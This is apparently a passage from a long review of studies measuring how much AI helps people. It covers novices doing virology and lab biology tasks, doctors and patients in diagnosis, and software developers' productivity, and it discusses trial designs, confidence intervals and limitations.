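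All-or-nothing marking makes the gains look larger than they are. If each virology question had six independent statements, the novices would have judged about 61% of statements correctly without AI and 81% with it, compared with 78% for the virologists. By this estimate, AI brought people with degrees in subjects like English and film to about the level of professional virologists, but not far above it.

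The novices also had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes, so the experts might have outscored the novices with as much time. Time can't explain the gap between the two groups of novices, though, because both had the same limit.

AI did not help on every task. In one long exercise in virus design, novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of AI's advantage because the novices no longer had to find the right source.

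### Why the models often did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using AI. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25.3% for the assisted novices. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, it scored 60.5% and they scored 42.2%. In these cases the novices would have scored higher by submitting the best model's answers.

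Novices with AI had no easy way of knowing which model was best or when to trust it. About 83% of them tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But novices with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Such overconfidence matters more in a laboratory, where one mistake can waste weeks of work, than on a written test.

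Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception, because novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But this part of the study had only 18 questions, with one participant on each. The novices got five right, and with two fewer they would have scored below the best model. Some participants also found questions online, which may have raised the novices' score.

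### Ten people and alternating conditions

The study had 57 participants, but only the ten without scientific backgrounds answered the question sets. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and most of them completed one coding task each. The results on the two virology and pathogen tests, where novices beat experts, therefore come from the same ten people. Some participants had experience testing or prompting AI models, so they may have been better than most novices at getting help from them.

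The researchers assigned conditions at random for the coding tasks but not for the question sets, where each person alternated between working with AI and working without it. Alternating has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but it also allows them to learn from a model and use that knowledge later in the condition without AI. That would make the measured uplift too small. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and people who expected AI to help may have tried harder when they had it. Neither problem seems big enough to account for a fivefold difference on the virology test, but the size of the effect could be quite different in another group.

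### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

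Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of a model workflow for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and a harmless virus, and kept the tasks separate. Participants knew what they had to achieve but got no protocol or technical help from staff, so they had to work out which method and equipment to use.

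The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site registered its main outcome in advance, so it couldn't choose the most favourable result afterwards. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

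Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

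The main outcome, in the last row, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. This result differs sharply from that of the computer-based study, whose participants used models from the same period.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant, but excluding the others weakens the protection that random assignment gives against existing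 differences between the groups.

People with AI also got further before failing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tracked progress through 22 steps across four tasks, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a single advantage at the start of a task could put the AI group ahead on every later step of that task.

### Why nine successes settle so little

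The main outcome is too imprecise to rule out that AI helps. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer succeeded in either group, so the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues calculate that if AI had truly doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group.

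The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A modest benefit is the best guess, but no benefit, or even slight harm, remains plausible. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it should carry less weight than a planned one.

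The trial did rule out the success rates that most specialists expected. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although they knew the laboratory work best. Experts may forget how hard their skills were to learn, but with only 17 virologists, the group's larger error could be partly chance.

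Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so their true success rate is unlikely to be above about 13%, and the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that very few novices could do this work in eight weeks with mid-2025 AI, but much weaker evidence about how much AI improved their chances.

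The results changed the forecasters' views of risk only a little. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it.

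### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. It concentrates on the DNA assembly task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. This can be done entirely on a computer, so AI should be good at it.

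Only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong method. The original study had made it look as if most people failed because they lacked practical skill, since it recorded 56 as requesting the correct materials. But many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones.

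Of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 31 had a faulty plan, and the models had often given them incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the low uplift may be partly due to the models' mistakes rather than a fixed barrier of practical skill. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written requests much better.

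The 41% may overestimate how often people with a faulty plan would have succeeded with the right pieces. Those who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and some of the others would probably have failed in the laboratory anyway. The analysis also doesn't show that AI made the task difficult, since people without AI succeeded about as often. Bad advice can explain why AI gave no advantage in DNA assembly, but the internet group had to overcome the same problem without AI.

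Better advice might have roughly doubled the AI group's success rate in DNA assembly, to about 32%. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a sound plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. But only 18% of the group produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks unless AI had also helped more people produce it.

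### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Whether models could provide that help depends partly on how much of laboratory work is tacit knowledge. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) uses a case from physics to discuss expertise that scientists pass on through direct contact. Scientists in Moscow reported measuring a property of sapphire with a precision that laboratories in the United States and Britain couldn't reproduce, and the failure led to mistrust between them.

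Biology has many similar skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Those who consider tacit knowledge a strong barrier to biological weapons argue that written instructions can't replace experience, however good the AI that writes them. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) stresses the many small decisions and corrections that never appear in a paper's methods section. A model that learns mostly from published text may have little information about them.

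The Active Site trial somewhat supports this view. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey physical technique better than text does. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan for assembling DNA, 17 still failed.

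Others think the tacit knowledge barrier is lower than it seems and has been falling for years. Revill and Jefferson, in a paper on biological weapons, argue that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of it. Videos, for example, let people watch a technique without meeting anyone who knows it. More than half of the trial's participants who had no AI learned to keep human cells alive, although scientists usually learn this from a mentor. This task, which depends heavily on practical judgement, also showed the biggest apparent gain from AI, while AI gave no advantage in DNA assembly, where much of the problem was computational. We would expect the opposite if tacit knowledge were the main limit on AI's usefulness.

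The reanalysis strengthens this second view, but only for one task. It shows that observers had mistaken many planning errors for a lack of manual skill. It doesn't show how many people would have produced the virus with better advice, and the success rate for virus production was below 20% in both groups. Treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier would be misleading, because novices overcame it fairly often in cell culture but much less often in virus production.

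Some of the trial's conditions also made success easier than it would be in real life, while others made it harder. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they worked only four hours a day, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask a person for help. Someone determined to succeed would have fewer of these restrictions and might keep trying for much longer than eight weeks. Many participants also made limited use of AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Still, participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably more successful at cell culture.

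### No laboratory trial yet with 2026 models

No one has published a laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models. Active Site intends to repeat its study, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials of more advanced models as future work. The forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find that 7% of people with AI completed the core tasks. They predicted this without the new analysis, which gives some reason to expect a higher figure.

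Most newer evidence is about models working alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, develops new computational methods and does simulated laboratory work. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench uses real laboratory data, but it also tests the model alone. These tests can show that the advice has improved, but not whether a novice would ask for it, recognise it as correct and manage to follow it.

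Trials are slow compared with AI development. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. In his article for METR, he proposes running a trial about every six months, testing several models at once, and using the results to check how to interpret cheaper tests of models alone.

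He also wants trials with trained scientists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions than novices can. For now, AI may be of limited help to them in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less with laboratory work. Trials with experts would also be harder to run than trials with novices. Righetti notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, and that success is harder to define when they attempt something new instead of following an established procedure.

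## Medicine, where most kinds of comparison have been tried

Researchers have compared AI systems with doctors using most of the methods tried in other fields, from exams to trials in working clinics, so medicine is a good field for checking whether AI's advantage shrinks as tests get closer to real work.

### Examinations and difficult written cases

Many early comparisons used licensing examinations, which have a pass mark of about 60%. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that language models now get nearly perfect scores. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) write in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that multiple-choice medical tests are saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models. These tests also include the relevant facts, as the virology questions do.

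Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a harder test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. A second AI system has the case file and reveals only what is asked for. If the file lacks a test result, the second system makes up a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis. An automated judge compares the diagnosis with the published one.

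Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One of them argues against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. With OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, the system got 80% of the cases right, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best of them got 41%. Most of the AI's lead came from o3 itself, which scored 78.6% without the panel. The panel mostly saved money, cutting the cost of a case from $7,850 to about $2,400 at similar accuracy.

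The doctors were at a disadvantage because all of them were generalists, who would normally refer such difficult cases to specialists, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. Microsoft had a good reason for the ban, since the journal's answers are online, but the ban makes 19.9% a poor estimate of what doctors can do.

A later version of the study, which *Science* published in October 2026, let doctors consult reference materials. They got 36.1% of the journal cases right and MAI-DxO got 83.2%, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The AI's lead was 47 percentage points, compared with about 60 in the earlier version, though different doctors may have taken part. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the system worked best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that the comparison still included no specialists. The study shows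 that AI beats generalists on cases they would refer to someone else, but not whether it would beat the right specialist or a hospital team.

The *Science* paper also added 325 records from emergency departments. The journal cases had included no healthy patients, so they could not penalize a system for suspecting a rare disease in everyone. On the emergency records, which cover more common complaints, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. Its lead was smaller than on the journal cases but still large. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation can't establish what would happen to patients and that a hospital study is planned.

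### Second opinions on real emergency patients

In another study, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 and two experienced physicians gave second opinions on 76 patients at a Boston emergency department, using the patients' records as they stood when doctors had to make decisions. Other physicians then rated the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI.

The difference was clearest at triage, when patients have just arrived and staff know the least about them. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, while the physicians did so for 50.0% and 55.3%. The sample was small, so o1's lead over the better physician amounted to nine patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the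 emergency department".

All three worked only from text, however, and a doctor at the bedside can also see how ill a patient looks. The study shows that o1 was good at reading records, which is only part of emergency medicine. The first version of the paper was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024). The version *Science* published in April 2026 did not have "superhuman" in its title.

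### Interviews with actors and with patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) gathers the information itself by interviewing the patient. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, 2026), Google compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios that each involved several visits. Actors played the patients, and specialists judged the results without knowing which were AMIE's. They found AMIE's overall management at least roughly as good as the doctors', and its plans more precise. The test suited AMIE because the scenarios followed published clinical guidelines and Google had built the system to consult such guidelines.

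AMIE then interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults at a Boston primary care clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it, but never had to. The study ran from April to November 2025 and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

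AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first choice was right for 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source of each list rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners. They also found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the treatment plans were, but rated the clinic's plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective.

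This comparison has several limitations. The clinic's staff received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their own diagnoses may have drawn on them. They could also examine the patient, which AMIE couldn't. For 52 of the 98 patients, the "final diagnosis" was a clinician's best judgement, with no test to confirm it. The patients were younger than the clinic's usual urgent cases, and the researchers excluded anyone with a mental health complaint.

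The study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it couldn't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. Google and the healthcare provider Included Health have begun a randomised study across the United States. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as still under way.

### When members of the public ask the questions

AMIE leads the conversation, as a doctor would, but people who consult an ordinary chatbot have to decide what to tell it. Bean and colleagues tested how well that works in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in Britain.

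Each participant read up to two of ten invented scenarios about a patient with symptoms at home. They then had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers gave some participants GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and told the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of that control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

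When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so perfect communication wouldn't have made their users reliable at that choice.

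The transcripts show that information went missing at two points.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition came up in the conversation | Relevant condition in the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened during the conversation, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which limited what the model could usefully reply. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek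 emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was larger, because people often left a relevant condition out of their answer even when it had come up in the conversation. A doctor's training helps with choosing among possible conditions, but the people in the study chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, while 38.7% of the conditions on people's final lists were relevant.

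Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to be right. The scoring can't explain why the control group, whose answers were marked the same way, beat the people with chatbots.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict the result. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 examination questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI system playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

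The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what AI could do. Still, the models' scores without participants show that they already had most of the medical knowledge they needed, so adding more wouldn't fix the problem.

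Users with some medical training may lose less. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial of 68 students, most about four years into their studies. Those with a chatbot chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases were in a single specialty and the two studies differ in other ways, but a student is more likely than a layperson to know which symptoms matter and to recognise a good answer. The novices in the biology uplift trials also had difficulty judging a model's advice.

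### Advice to clinicians at work

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, a tool called AI Consult reads the patient's electronic record as the clinician fills it in and offers advice, without being asked, when it detects a possible mistake. Penda and OpenAI evaluated it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that this study covered about 40,000 visits and linked the tool to more complete notes and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

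Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to find out whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool, which used GPT-4o. From April to July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics worked either with the tool or without it. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, so the trial compared these clinicians with and without AI, not AI with doctors.

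An expert panel found that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

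Clinicians with the tool did write better notes. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, they were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, with about 1.7 times the odds for each. The University of Birmingham reported this result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the trial found no improvement in several decisions checked separately, including antibiotic prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure, so part of the gain may have been in what clinicians wrote down rather than in what they did.

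Clinicians also left good advice unused. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. This resembles the second loss in Bean and colleagues' study, even though these users were trained clinicians. Health workers sometimes do act on such advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports that those at two clinics in Nigeria changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after receiving AI feedback, though the changes weren't necessarily improvements.

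A benefit would be hard to detect in a trial like Penda's, even if the advice were excellent, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. The researchers were told that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which may leave less room for improvement than elsewhere.

AI's advantage over people shrinks across these studies as they become more realistic, but the studies also used different models. MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whereas the trials in Britain and Kenya used GPT-4o. Weaker models could therefore explain some of the decline. Bean and colleagues' study is the best evidence that realism matters in itself, since it tested the same models on the same scenarios with and without human users. No randomised trial has yet reported how patients fare when their clinicians use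 a late-2026 model.

### The radiologist prediction

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. He expected AI to read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiology looked easy to automate. The writer Deena Mousa, quoted in Inside Story, notes that its inputs are digital, its tasks involve recognising patterns, and it has clear benchmarks.

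Hinton was partly right about accuracy. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which AI alone did better than radiologists, whose performance didn't improve with its help. But the economist Joshua Gans writes that image-reading systems do well mainly at detection tasks with plenty of clean data. Many conditions have too few reliably labelled images to train a system. A system also can't take any scan and identify what is wrong with the patient, so someone has to know what to look for and choose the right tool.

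Even a system that is more accurate on average will make some mistakes that a person wouldn't. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that this leaves radiologists checking the AI's decisions. Checking takes time, which may be one reason AI has saved radiologists less work than its promoters promised. The radiologist Andrew Moriarity told Issue Number One (2026) that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary ones, and he thinks AI in healthcare is at a similarly early stage.

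Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists now looks wrong. American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that radiologists' average salary that year was $571,000 and that demand for them is growing fast. The job site Indeed told CNN that it had more radiology vacancies in 2025 than five years earlier. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in the field will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

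The usual explanation is that demand for radiologists has outgrown supply because the population is ageing and doctors are ordering more scans. Reading images is also only part of the job. But high pay and full employment don't show that AI has had no effect. If the number of scans is growing faster than the number of radiologists, AI could be doing a good deal of the work while radiologists stay as busy as ever.

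## Evidence from workplaces and employment records

Companies have now used AI long enough for researchers to measure how much work people get done with it and whether employers are hiring fewer people. Software developers are among the heaviest users of AI and have been the subjects of the most careful trials.

### A trial in which AI slowed experts down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The trial therefore measured AI's effect on the productivity of experts doing work they knew extremely well.

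Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs that needed fixing, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting one job into several. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

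The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

With only 16 developers, the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The 19% figure also depends on an adjustment for task difficulty. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that those tasks happened to be slightly harder.

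Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found signs that the size of the projects and the developers' unwritten knowledge of them contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

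Models have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because many claims about AI and productivity rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the second trial's result differed from the first's, but warns that the new result is unreliable.

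| Developers | Trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. But METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers were no longer willing to do half their work without AI. One, used to AI by then, compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking". Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Another developer completed none of the tasks that were assigned by coin flip to be done without AI.

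A trial can miss a real benefit if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves an hour and a half out of ten, or 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

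The developers' refusal to work without AI does not prove that it makes them much faster. Those in the first trial thought they were faster with AI when they were slower. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and people might refuse to give up a tool for that reason alone.

### Surveys and counts of finished work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but it may not matter much to the project.

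Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

In the Microsoft study *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) measured the output of tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. They estimate that engineers who adopted the agents Claude Code or Copilot CLI merged about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted throughout the four months. Most of these engineers could already use AI in their code editors, so the estimate covers the effect of adding agents to older AI tools, not the effect of AI as a whole.

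The engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those already producing the most code were more likely to try them, so it is hard to separate the agents' effect from the reasons people had for adopting them. A count of merged changes can also rise because people divide the same work into smaller pieces, which METR's trials were designed to prevent. Many developers probably do work faster with AI now, but the evidence does not show how much faster, and none of it supports the threefold gain that people report.

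### Many businesses use AI, but fewer have seen productivity gains

Surveys find that most organisations now use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of organisations surveyed in 2025 used it. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so surveys that leave out the smallest businesses will find higher adoption rates.

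A business can count as an AI user without having changed much. In almost every business function, fewer than 10% of organisations had deployed AI agents in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Just 31% of the French firms that used generative AI said they had already seen productivity gains. Genre and Parpais report that firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

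AI can produce large gains on particular tasks even though few companies report gains. Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI raised productivity by 14% to 15% in customer support and by 26% in software development. If a task takes up a tenth of an employee's week, a 26% productivity gain on it has little effect on the company's profits. Employment statistics are also limited evidence of AI's abilities while adoption is shallow, because a system can't replace many people at a business that barely uses it.

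### What an exposure score measures

To look for effects on jobs, economists first decide which occupations AI is most likely to affect. They use measures of occupational exposure, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used to do.

The best-known measure of occupations' exposure to language models comes from *GPTs Are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024). For each task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. In the version most employment studies use, a task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, has an exposure of 0.6.

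The Anthropic Economic Index estimates how many conversations with Claude concern each occupation's tasks, and whether people hand over the whole task or work on it with the model.

A high score on either measure doesn't mean AI performs at expert level. The raters predicted how much time a model would save, but nobody tested the model against a professional on each task. Even if the prediction is right, an accountant who finishes a task in half the time with a model still does part of the work. The usage index counts requests, including those that produced bad answers.

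Exposure also has little to do with how much expertise a job requires. On the first measure, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks have relatively high exposure among jobs that are hard to do from home, while lawyers have relatively low exposure among jobs that are easy to do from home. Researchers usually rank occupations by score and divide them into five groups, so there would be a "most exposed" fifth even if AI could do very little. The scores also don't rise when a better model comes out, unless someone rates the tasks again.

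### Young workers in the most exposed jobs

The most discussed study of AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. It followed firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. It matched job titles to AI exposure scores and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

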